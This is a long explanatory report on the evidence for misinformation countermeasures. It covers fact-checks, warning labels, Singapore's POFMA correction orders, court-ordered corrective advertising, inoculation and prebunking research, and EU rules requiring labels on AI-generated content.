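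Corrections may also make people think a false claim is more widely believed. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, surveyed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics, using real rumours about the Games. People who had seen a false claim debunked were no more likely to believe it afterwards, but they were slightly more likely to think that their fellow citizens did (d = 0.125). That inference is reasonable, since people usually debunk claims that someone believes. The effect could matter for a rumour of panic buying, where people act on what they expect others to do.

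### How long the effect lasts

Coppock and colleagues questioned their participants again after at least a week, when 66% of the original effect remained. In a smaller group questioned a third time, more than two weeks after the start, 50% remained. The effect is the difference between people who saw both the falsehood and the fact-check and people who saw neither. It was about six points at first, so roughly four points would remain after a week and three after two.

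Other estimates of how much of the effect lasts are lower. Porter and Wood retested participants in three of their four countries after two weeks and found that 40% of the effect remained. They could still detect an improvement on 11 of 17 issues. In their 2021 experiments, reported in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, 39% of the effect remained after two weeks. The main dissenters, Carey and colleagues (2022), found that fact-checks of Covid-19 claims worked at first in the United States and Britain but that the gains then disappeared, even among people who had seen the fact-checks repeatedly.

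It's unclear why the results differ. Carey and colleagues tested fewer claims, and people were hearing so much about Covid-19 at the time that a single fact-check might have had little lasting influence. If so, their result may be the better guide to any subject that dominates the news. It hardly matters if a correction's effect fades when the rumour is as short-lived as the Woodlands one, but a vaccine correction that loses half its effect in a fortnight would need repeating many times over the life of the claim.

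Repeating a falsehood also increases belief in it, and van der Linden and colleagues report that the first few exposures add the most. Coppock and colleagues did not show participants the falsehood again between surveys, so the estimate of 66% is probably too high for someone who reads one correction on Monday and five AI-written variants of the claim by Friday.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

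Changing people's beliefs does little to change their attitudes. Coppock and colleagues asked participants to rate the politicians and organisations in the claims on a 100-point scale from cold to warm. Fact-checks and falsehoods each moved these ratings by less than a quarter of a point. Earlier studies found similar results. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues (2019), Donald Trump's supporters accepted a fact-check of one of his false claims but thought no less of him. Porter and Wood's vaccine corrections made beliefs more accurate in ten countries, with no detectable change in attitudes to vaccines.

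There is much less evidence about votes. Among the studies that Coppock and colleagues review, Guess (2020) found that reading false news stories affected how people said they would vote, and Wintersieck (2017) found that viewers rated a candidate's debate performance more highly after a fact-check confirmed the candidate's statements. Neither study measured votes. In health research, van der Linden and colleagues judge that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, modest ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions, and that few studies measure behavior.

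The gap between correcting beliefs and changing attitudes matters more for some POFMA orders than for others. A commuter who stops believing that Woodlands station has closed will take the train, because the belief was his only reason not to. But ministers often invoke public confidence in the government, which is an attitude. Corrections in these experiments hardly changed attitudes, so a notice may correct a false belief without restoring any confidence. A single reading of the falsehoods hardly changed attitudes either, which suggests that they do less damage than ministers fear. Short experiments can't show whether that holds after years of hostile posts from the same site.

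### Warning labels and their side effects

Warning labels are shorter than corrections and easier to apply in bulk. Martel and Rand reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that labels generally reduce both belief in false posts and willingness to share them. In 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans, published in 2024, they found that labels from fact-checkers cut belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. Even among those who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by about 13%. Labels that add an explanation tend to do somewhat better, according to the research summary in He, Horne and Nevo (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*.

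Warning labels can make unlabelled false claims more believable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unlabelled. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants rated the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate than a control group did. Pennycook and colleagues called this the *implied truth effect*. Some readers take the absence of a warning to mean that somebody has checked the claim. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, quotes their concern that warnings on blatant falsehoods could make "potentially more insidious" ones look better.

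Some of this inference is perfectly rational. Suppose 30% of the posts in a feed are false, and fact-checkers label a share c of the false posts and none of the true ones. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is then

0.3 × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − 0.3 × c)

If 30% of posts are false and fact-checkers label half of those, about 18% of unlabelled posts are false, and a reader is right to trust them more. If fact-checkers label only one false post in a hundred, the figure is 29.8%, and the missing label is almost no evidence that a post is true. The harm comes when readers overestimate coverage, because someone who assumes that half of false posts are labelled, when only one in a hundred is, will trust the other 99 far too much. Generative AI could widen that error without any change to the labels, because the share of false posts that get one would fall while readers' assumptions stayed the same.

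Marking true posts as verified removes the ambiguity, and it eliminated the implied truth effect in a second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checks confirming true claims about the Olympics produced large and lasting gains in accuracy (d between 0.71 and 0.91). Fact-checkers seldom publish such confirmations (*Fact-check?*, 2026), and none of the orders available under POFMA marks a claim as true.

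Warning labels on accurate content make people believe it less, which researchers call the *tainted truth effect*. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, 705 Americans checked political headlines with an AI chatbot and changed their trust in the headlines even when the chatbot's answer was wrong or inconclusive. A correction can persuade people even when it is wrong, so if a minister ordered a mistaken one, readers would probably shift their beliefs towards the mistake.

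Even accurate interventions can make people doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. Hoes and colleagues also tested versions written to avoid this, for instance by criticising the claim rather than the person who made it, but these had much the same side effect.

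This drawback matters because people already err on the side of doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this side effect. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant for false or true claims. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, the added scepticism about true claims had vanished, and so had the reduction in belief in false ones.

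### How artificial the settings are

Most of these experiments show everyone the correction almost at once and give participants little else to look at. Researchers also pay the participants, many of whom take surveys regularly and know that their answers are expected. People scrolling through a feed don't have these reasons to pay attention. Coppock and colleagues found that fact-checks worked better on some kinds of people than others, and suspected that this was because some spent longer reading.

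Walter and colleagues found that the effect of fact-checking shrank towards zero as study designs came closer to real conditions. But in two experiments on a mock Facebook feed, described in Knight Foundation's *Facebook's responsibility* (2020), fact-checks improved accuracy considerably even though participants could skip the falsehood, the correction or both. Jennings and Stroud (2021) used a similar mock feed and found an improvement only among Democrats, so the question remains open.

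Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns what people share, since nobody can survey a whole audience's beliefs before and after a post. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* estimates that fact-checks reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and that this came entirely from stories rated "False", not from those with milder verdicts. Publishing a fact-check also more than doubled the rate at which users deleted posts about the story, and users whose posts had featured in a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. The 8% reduction is far smaller than the one in Martel and Rand's experiments, where sharing of labelled headlines fell by about a quarter. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect a smaller effect on a real platform, where people can ignore a correction or never see it.

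## Do corrections still work when the state orders them?

Ordered corrections probably do lower belief, but they have lowered it far less in public than similar messages did in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a POFMA notice. Readers may respond differently to a correction when a minister has ruled on the claim, or when the person who made the claim has to publish the notice. The best measurements of ordered corrections come from two American advertising cases, about mouthwash and cigarettes.

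### Singapore's own survey

The most direct evidence on POFMA is a 2023 survey by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank in Singapore. Benjamin Ang and Xue Zhang summarised it in RSIS's *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024). The team asked about ten cases in which ministers had used the law and analysed 1,004 responses. In every case, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the government's clarification rather than the original post. Over half agreed that POFMA effectively prevented falsehoods from spreading, but only slightly more than a third thought it stopped people creating them. That lower figure fits the government's experience with The Online Citizen. MDDI complained that it had kept publishing falsehoods despite 24 correction directions in six years.

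Ang and Zhang concluded that the law was "fit for purpose". The 80% figure can't support that, because the survey had no control group to show how many people would have believed the post without the notice. Suppose 80% side with the government in some case. The notice changed about five minds in a hundred if 75% would have rejected the post anyway, but about fifty if only 30% would have.

There are other reasons to expect a high figure. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted in a survey about a government law. The question also showed everyone both the post and the clarification, while ordinary readers may not see both. And choosing the clarification over the post is a weaker test than a belief rating, since someone can pick the official version while still suspecting that the rumour was partly true.

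Ang and Zhang described the full study as forthcoming in October 2024 and didn't report how the team recruited its respondents. No experiment with real POFMA notices appears to have followed.

### Listerine, 1978 to 1980

The Listerine case is a hard test for any correction because the belief that the mouthwash helped against colds was more than half a century old when the corrections aired. Its makers had advertised it directly to the public for that purpose since 1921, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), which upheld the order.

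On television, the required denial that Listerine prevents colds had to be spoken and shown on screen at the same time, without music. The company spliced the sentence into an existing commercial about bad breath. Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement With Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, summarise two surveys taken after the campaign had run for 18 months. One found a 21% reduction in "salient beliefs", meaning false beliefs that also mattered to the person. The other found an 11% decrease in the false beliefs themselves, though it's unclear whether that means 11% of the original level or 11 percentage points. Either way, most of the false belief remained after the campaign.

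Armstrong and colleagues then tested the same commercial in the laboratory. Participants watched a deceptive Listerine advert and a correction, mixed in with adverts for other products. Before and after the correction, the researchers scored each participant's false beliefs by multiplying how strongly the participant believed each of three claims by how much that claim mattered to them, then adding the results. The real corrective commercial cut the average score by 62%. Two corrections written for the research, one presented as coming from the company and the other from the Federal Trade Commission, cut it by 73% and 71%.

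The commercial removed about three-fifths of the false belief in a laboratory, but belief among the public fell by only about a fifth after it aired. The researchers think this is because people in the laboratory had to watch the whole commercial, while viewers at home had seen the bad-breath advert many times and had no reason to notice a new sentence in the middle. Personal experience may also have worked against the correction, because colds go away on their own and someone who gargled with Listerine for thirty winters would have seen it "work" every time.

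Because the campaign was national, the public surveys had no comparison group that hadn't seen the adverts and could only compare beliefs before and after. News coverage of the case may have caused some of the drop in belief. If so, the adverts reduced belief by even less than the surveys recorded.

### Cigarettes, 2017 onwards

The tobacco companies had to run a bigger campaign for their corrective statements. The order required full-page adverts in at least 50 newspapers on five dates, plus prime-time television spots five times a week for a year, according to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements*. The companies later had to put the statements on their websites and in cigarette packs. From October 2023 to June 2025 they also had to display them in about 200,000 shops, as *Self-reported exposure and reactions to cigarette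 corrective statements at the point-of-sale* describes.

Researchers asked Americans in large national surveys whether they remembered seeing the court-ordered tobacco corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) analysed the first survey, and *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020) analysed a later one. The figures for shop signs come from *Point-of-sale, court-ordered, cigarette-related corrective statements* (2026).

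| Survey | Where the statements had appeared | Adults who recalled them | Current smokers who recalled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Television and newspapers | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| 2019 | Also company websites and cigarette packs | 45.8% | 66.8% |
| 2024 | Signs in shops | 36.5% | 52.9% |

For comparison, the American government's anti-smoking campaign, Tips from Former Smokers, reached almost 80% of smokers in three months. In the 2018 survey, recall of the court-ordered statements was lowest among people with no education beyond high school, at 34.5%, and also below average among adults under 35.

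Seeing the statements doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Berry, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising*, surveyed the same 470 smokers and non-smokers in November 2017, as the campaign began, and again in June 2018. Their beliefs about smoking did not change. Only 20% remembered seeing the adverts, and Simpson and Burton (2022), in *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*, report no change in that group's beliefs either. These results are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because 20% of the sample is only about 94 people, too few to reveal a small effect, and most participants already accepted that smoking was harmful, which left little to correct.

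In the 2019 survey, 66% of smokers who had seen several of the statements were seriously considering quitting, compared with 53% of those who had seen none. But smokers who want to quit may pay more attention to messages about smoking, and those who had seen the statements were no more likely to have tried to quit.

Earlier versions of the statements had been highly effective at reversing misconceptions in a 2011 study, so the tobacco case repeats the Listerine pattern. Some of the gap comes from weaknesses in the final campaign. The companies won appeals that removed an opening line saying they had "deliberately deceived the American public". The adverts were blocks of text and ran on broadcast and cable television when less than a third of young adults had a cable or satellite subscription. They also ran eleven years after the judgment. In *Correcting Corrective Advertising*, a law student's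 article on the American remedy, Gupta (2023) argues that such delays let false beliefs become entrenched and that a very late correction can revive the old claims.

POFMA avoids some of these problems. Its notices normally appear within days and on the offending post itself, where readers have some chance of seeing them. The notice in The Straits Times was closer to the American model. MCI (2023), as MDDI was then called, told parliament that it tries to have a notice reach at least as many readers as the falsehood did. That is an ambitious aim for a notice in one newspaper, given that the tobacco companies' statements ran on prime-time television for a year and about six in ten adults didn't remember them.

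### Does it matter who does the correcting?

In a 1972 experiment described by Gupta, H. Keith Hunt showed participants a corrective advert attributed to a government agency, a consumer organisation, a competitor or the brand itself. Hunt expected the agency and the consumer group to be more persuasive, but all four sources had about the same effect on attitudes to the brand. The Listerine researchers also found no significant difference between the company's real advert and the one attributed to the Federal Trade Commission.

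The source did matter for the offender's reputation. In Hunt's experiment, people thought a company was much less truthful once it had to admit in its own advert that its earlier claims were false. *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) reports that national telephone surveys during the Listerine campaign found a small but significant drop in the company's image. *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations* (Johar, 1996) reports that the effect depends on what people thought of the company beforehand. After a company corrected itself, only people who had liked it thought less of it, and only people who had already disliked it thought less of the brand.

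This may not carry over to politics. The regulator in these studies had no stake in whether mouthwash cures colds, but a home affairs minister who corrects a claim about executions is defending his own ministry, and readers know it. That could make his correction less persuasive. Adam Berinsky (2017) found that the most persuasive refutations of a rumour about American health care reform came from politicians who seemed to be speaking against their own side's interest.

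Corrections work less well on people who distrust the corrector. In Martel and Rand's experiments, fact-checkers' warning labels changed beliefs about half as much among the people who trusted fact-checkers least as they did overall. The gap was narrower for sharing, which the labels cut by about 17% in the least trusting group and 25% overall. If the notices ministers order work the same way, they would still do some good on a page read mostly by the government's opponents. But they may well not, because distrust of the state is stronger than distrust of a fact-checking website.

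Singapore is about as favourable a setting as an official correction could have. Choo, Chew and Gee (2026), in *Who Believes, Who Doubts, Who Participates?*, surveyed 1,981 residents in late 2024 and sorted them into five groups by outlook. Four groups, together making up over 80% of respondents, had moderate to high confidence in the country's main institutions and rated the government above business and civil society. The fifth group, 17.9% of respondents, had much less confidence in all these institutions.

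National averages may still overstate how well POFMA corrections work. The three most frequent recipients of orders in the law's first five years were all government critics. Their regular readers presumably come disproportionately from the distrustful fifth, so the people who see correction notices most often may be the least inclined to accept them.

There is much less evidence from places where people distrust the government. The closest match is an experiment by Haifeng Huang (2017) with Chinese internet users, who read rumours hostile to the government and, in some cases, a rebuttal. The rebuttals generally lowered belief in the rumour, but they restored trust in the government only when they came with solid and vivid evidence or were backed by public figures seen as independent. A POFMA notice that contains only a verdict and a link lacks both.

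### Does an order draw attention, or look like suppression?

Critics of correction laws often argue that an official order advertises the falsehood. Good evidence suggests that blocking can do this. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that after China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to get round the block, then used it to reach other censored material. Singapore's few blocking orders could have a similar effect. Its correction directions leave the post up, so users have nothing to get round.

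State-ordered corrections can still publicize the posts they correct, as happened when the BBC reported on Facebook's first notice. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, fact-checks lowered belief by more than twice as much as the falsehoods had raised it, so this publicity should do no harm on average when it leads people to a post with a clear notice. The risk is that others will hear the claim from a friend or see a screenshot with the notice cropped out.

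By a rough estimate from the same ratio, each existing reader who sees a correction makes up for more than two new readers who see only the claim. An order would therefore do more harm than good only if it drew a lot of publicity and most of the new readers never saw the correction. Less publicity would be enough if the notice were weak or readers soon forgot it.

The complaint that orders look like suppression is harder to dismiss. In *Singapore Government Demand for Correction* (2023), Asia Sentinel introduced its compulsory notice by saying that "we stand by our story" and that it might answer the government later. A sympathetic reader could easily take the notice as evidence of pressure. When the government later issued a direction against East Asia Forum over an article by the historian Michael Barr, the journal replied that three of the four claims in the order were not based on what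 Barr had written. MASSA (2025), an association of scholars who study Malaysia and Singapore, circulated that reply and stressed that the journal uses anonymous peer review. By then, the public argument was much more about what the article had said than about whether it was true.

These cases show how a publisher can undercut a notice, but not how many readers side with the publisher. The closest evidence is the 2024 survey about the tobacco signs. Of the adults who had seen them, 53.6% trusted the information and 49.3% supported the court's order. Smokers, whom the companies had misled most directly, were less likely to support it. A judge ordered those signs after a full trial, on a subject where the science is settled, so a minister's order about a political dispute may well do worse in a country with similar levels of trust.

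Green is even more pessimistic in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*. He reviews 18 experiments and finds no evidence that government-ordered disclaimers help consumers, and he argues that telling people to change their behaviour often has the opposite effect. But a disclaimer is usually a general caution, while a correction answers a particular false claim, and the research on corrections is much more encouraging.

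### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have randomly shown some people a POFMA notice and withheld it from others. No one seems to have tested the same correction in Singapore under the names of a ministry, a court and a fact-checker, or compared a notice that the offender posts with one that the platform adds. Facebook's phrase "is legally required to tell you" might make readers take the correction more seriously, or it might make them think Facebook disagrees with it. No public estimate exists of how many people follow the link to the government's facts, or of whether trust in a ministry rises or falls as it issues more orders.

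Some of this would be easy to test. RSIS already had ten real cases and about a thousand respondents. If it had shown the notices to a random half of the respondents and asked everyone to rate the posts, it could have reliably detected an effect as small as about d = 0.18, well below the 0.3 to 0.4 typical of fact-checks. Until someone runs this test, the fact-check figures are the best available guess for a detailed notice in a high-trust country. They are probably too high for a notice that gives only a verdict, or for readers who distrust the government.

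An experiment that assigns people to read a post can't show whether a correction order would have led them to look for it. Meta and X could compare how often people opened and shared a post before and after its notice went up, but neither company appears to have published those figures for any POFMA order.

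## Does warning people in advance work better?

Warning people before they see a falsehood seems to work about as well as correcting them afterwards. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each participant read a misleading article about climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. Some first read a prebunk that explained common misleading strategies, some read a debunk afterwards, and a control group read neither. Both messages roughly halved the odds that a participant strongly agreed with the false claim, and debunks lowered agreement by about three percentage points more than prebunks.

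The main attraction of prebunking is that a warning about a common trick might protect people against falsehoods that nobody has written yet. A correction can only come after the falsehood appears, and each claim needs a new one. Prebunking would therefore be valuable if AI can produce new versions of a falsehood faster than officials can answer them.

### How inoculation works

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A warning is meant to motivate people to resist misleading arguments. People also see a weakened version of the argument with a refutation, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full version.

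A warning can target a single claim. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, showed Americans a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Without a prior warning, participants' average estimate of the scientific consensus fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who had first read an inoculation message on the subject, it rose from 85% to 92%.

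To warn people in advance, somebody has to predict the claim. Governments can sometimes do this. In February 2022 the United States warned that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. But nobody could have predicted the Woodlands rumour in time to warn commuters.

A warning about a technique can cover falsehoods that haven't been written yet, because the same tricks recur in very different false claims. It also doesn't require anyone to rule on what is true. However, Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that inoculation against techniques has smaller effects than inoculation against specific content. A falsehood may also use none of the tricks. A false report that a station has closed needs no scapegoat or emotional language, and someone using AI to write falsehoods could ask for a neutral tone.

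### Spotting a trick and disbelieving a falsehood

The best-known test of warnings about manipulation techniques used five cartoon videos, each about 90 seconds long. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made them with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and reported the results in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six laboratory experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique being tested.

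The videos made people better at recognising the techniques (d = 0.28 to 0.68). They had less effect on how well people told trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d = 0.10 to 0.44) and on which posts people said they would share (d = 0.10 to 0.34).

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of these viewers which technique a headline used. It asked similar users who hadn't seen the videos the same questions, and 22,632 people answered in all. The viewers recognised about 5% more of the techniques than the other users did. The effect size was 0.09 on h, a scale for comparing two percentages, which was below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect they cared about.

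Each view cost about five cents. An effect size of h = 0.09 corresponds to a gain of at most 4.5 percentage points, so each extra correct answer took at least 22 views, or a little over a dollar. That is cheap if the answers reflect something useful.

It isn't clear that warning people in advance works better. One test headline claimed that caffeine must either work for four hours or do nothing. Someone can learn to recognize that as a false dichotomy and still be just as likely to believe a false report that a station has closed. The posts used in the laboratory weren't necessarily false. All six YouTube headlines contained a trick, so viewers who had started to see manipulation everywhere might also have scored better.

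People may also fail to use the lesson when nobody is asking them about it. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the video about emotional language in a simulated feed. They ran four experiments with 3,832 people, whom they told to behave as they would on a real platform. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts that researchers had written to test for emotional manipulation, and the effect was small (d = 0.16). It had no effect on sharing when the feed contained real tweets or mixed in posts that used other tricks.

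A British experiment had more encouraging results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people real misinformation on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the misinformation more than "false" tags did. Wang and colleagues measured engagement with emotional posts, true or false, which may explain part of the difference.

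### Better judgement or more doubt?

Someone can reject more falsehoods just by becoming harder to convince. Suppose a reader judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Before playing a training game, she accepts 98 of the true ones and 84 of the false ones. Afterwards she accepts 84 and 50. The gap between the number of true and false headlines she accepts has grown from 14 to 34, but she may be no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

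Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates skill from caution. It assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of truth, that true headlines give a stronger impression on average, and that she accepts any headline above a certain threshold. Her skill, or discrimination, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines make:

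d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 98% is about 2, 84% is about 1 and 50% is 0. Her d′ is 2 − 1 = 1 before the game and 1 − 0 = 1 afterwards. She has only raised her threshold, a change psychologists call response bias. Subtracting one average from the other, as Guay and colleagues recommend, would have shown an improvement.

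Her new threshold could easily make her worse off. If five in every 100 headlines she sees are false, she now makes about 18 mistakes per 100 instead of about six, and most of the 18 are true stories she rejects.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, players learn the techniques of misinformation by using them to win followers. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players called more headlines of both kinds false.

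Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more doubtful overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as test posts with unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more of them wouldn't remove it. He still became more inclined to think that inoculation works.

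One of the best results for *Bad News* has not held up well. In a study of 1,002 people in India, the game appeared to improve discrimination by d = 0.45, but everyone rated the same set of headlines before playing and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had half of 150 Indian participants rate the sets in the opposite order. They found no significant change in discrimination or response bias, though a sample that size could miss an effect much below d = 0.3.

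In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the games by adding exercises with feedback. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, in an experiment with 2,558 people, players who did the exercises improved their discrimination by only 0.06.

In October 2026, Guo, Ye and colleagues published the most relevant test for AI-made falsehoods, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify the persuasion strategies in misinformation and which of them tend to occur together. They turned the results into a briefing for readers, with a reminder that a persuasive strategy doesn't prove a claim false. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, one of three alternatives or no briefing.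 Everyone rated 20 claims on a 7-point scale, and AI had written all the false ones.

The briefing did not make people cynical. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points (d = 0.15), but this could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on claims that participants said were unfamiliar, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones.

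A defence against new falsehoods should produce a gain on unfamiliar claims, but the evidence for this gain is fragile. The plausible range for the 0.42 estimate runs from 0.03 to 0.80. Participants also reported their familiarity with the claims after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers, and 85% of people finished the strategy briefings, compared with 92% for the other versions.

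Guo and colleagues also gave the strategies to an AI that was writing falsehoods. A language model simulating readers rated its claims 2.94 out of 7 for believability, up from 2.68. Briefing the simulated readers more than cancelled this increase, but real readers would have to receive the briefing beforehand and remember it.

### How long the protection lasts

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to see how quickly inoculation fades. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The effects below are differences from a control group, measured as Cohen's d.

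| Inoculation | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days, so it faded at least as fast as most fact-checks do. The video's effect lasted longer but was small to begin with, and the experiment may overstate how long it lasts. Participants took a test straight after watching, which Maertens and colleagues found helps people retain the lesson, and most YouTube viewers don't get a test.

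The most effective booster for the video was a short reminder of how to spot emotional manipulation (0.44). Reminding people only that misinformation is a threat did little more than no booster (0.26 against 0.23). Across the experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how well the protection lasted.

Forgetting is a bigger problem for warnings than for corrections. A correction arrives while the claim is circulating, but people must still remember a general warning whenever the falsehood appears. That suggests repeating warnings regularly, or timing them for a known event such as an election.

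### Who would choose the warnings?

A minister can't use POFMA to order a true prebunk, because the law allows action only once someone has communicated a false statement. A general correction direction comes close, since it gives advance warning to readers who haven't yet seen the claim. A different law could require platforms to carry warnings routinely, much as many countries require health warnings on every cigarette packet.

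So far, technology companies have run the largest campaigns. Before the 2024 European elections, Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot, a non-profit that works on online harms, made videos about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking information out of context. The videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 1.53% in Google's own surveys on YouTube.

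The videos were also tested on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The 50-second versions slightly helped participants rate manipulative posts as more manipulative than neutral ones (d = 0.08 to 0.12). A meta-analysis cited in the study puts the average effect of inoculation on telling reliable from unreliable information at 0.20. The videos also made participants more likely to name a manipulation technique in posts that didn't use one. Only about 3% of those asked remembered seeing the campaign, but it had run in just five of the 12 countries.

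Public bodies have mostly done this on a smaller scale. Britain's Cabinet Office helped to develop *Go Viral!*, and since 2019 the Australian Electoral Commission has run a campaign urging voters to check their sources. In October 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency opened a web page that explained, among other things, why vote counts change after election night. Warning systems run by a government also need protection from that government. President Trump fired the agency's director that November, after he had contradicted claims of election fraud.

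An official source doesn't necessarily weaken a warning. In the experiment by Bruns and colleagues, naming the European Commission as the source made no overall difference. People with little trust in the EU found the misleading article more credible after a debunk from the Commission than after an anonymous one, but prebunks showed no such pattern. The experiment measured trust after the messages, so the pattern among people with little trust is only suggestive.

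The stronger objection is that governments could abuse advance warnings. When a published claim is corrected, readers can judge it for themselves and a court can decide whether it was true, but neither can do so before the claim is published. A minister who expected an embarrassing story could tell the public to disbelieve it before any newspaper printed it.

Technique warnings make that harder, but the choice of techniques is political too. Opposition parties spend much of their time attacking the government's record in emotional language, often fairly. If a ministry taught voters to treat emotional appeals and attacks on opponents as signs of manipulation, the government would benefit from any extra doubt about the opposition.

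A mandate would be easiest to defend if it covered only election procedure and an independent electoral commission wrote the warnings. The same rumours about ballots and counting recur at most elections, the commission knows the facts because it runs the process, and a fixed polling day lets it schedule repeat warnings.

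## Does a label saying "made with AI" weaken a message?

In experiments so far, labeling a message as AI-made has done little to weaken it. Lawmakers have still mostly responded to AI-made falsehoods by requiring these labels, rather than corrections or advance warnings.

Labels are attractive because they don't require anyone to decide what is true. Before a minister can correct a fake news clip about Woodlands station, his staff must check whether trains were stopping there. To label the clip, a platform only needs to know that software produced it, and the software can record that when it makes the file. One method attaches a signed record of the tool and any later edits. Another, watermarking, hides a pattern in the pixels or the wording. Computers can check millions of files for either, but they can't detect false claims this way because those carry no such mark.

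The European Commission describes its labelling rules as a response to misinformation and manipulation at scale, as well as to fraud and impersonation. A label can help with misinformation only if people treat a message differently once they know a machine made it.

### What the rules require

The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act. Its labelling rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

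Organisations that use AI systems must tell the audience directly, with a visible or audible label, when they publish deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The rule also covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a common EU icon for the labels.

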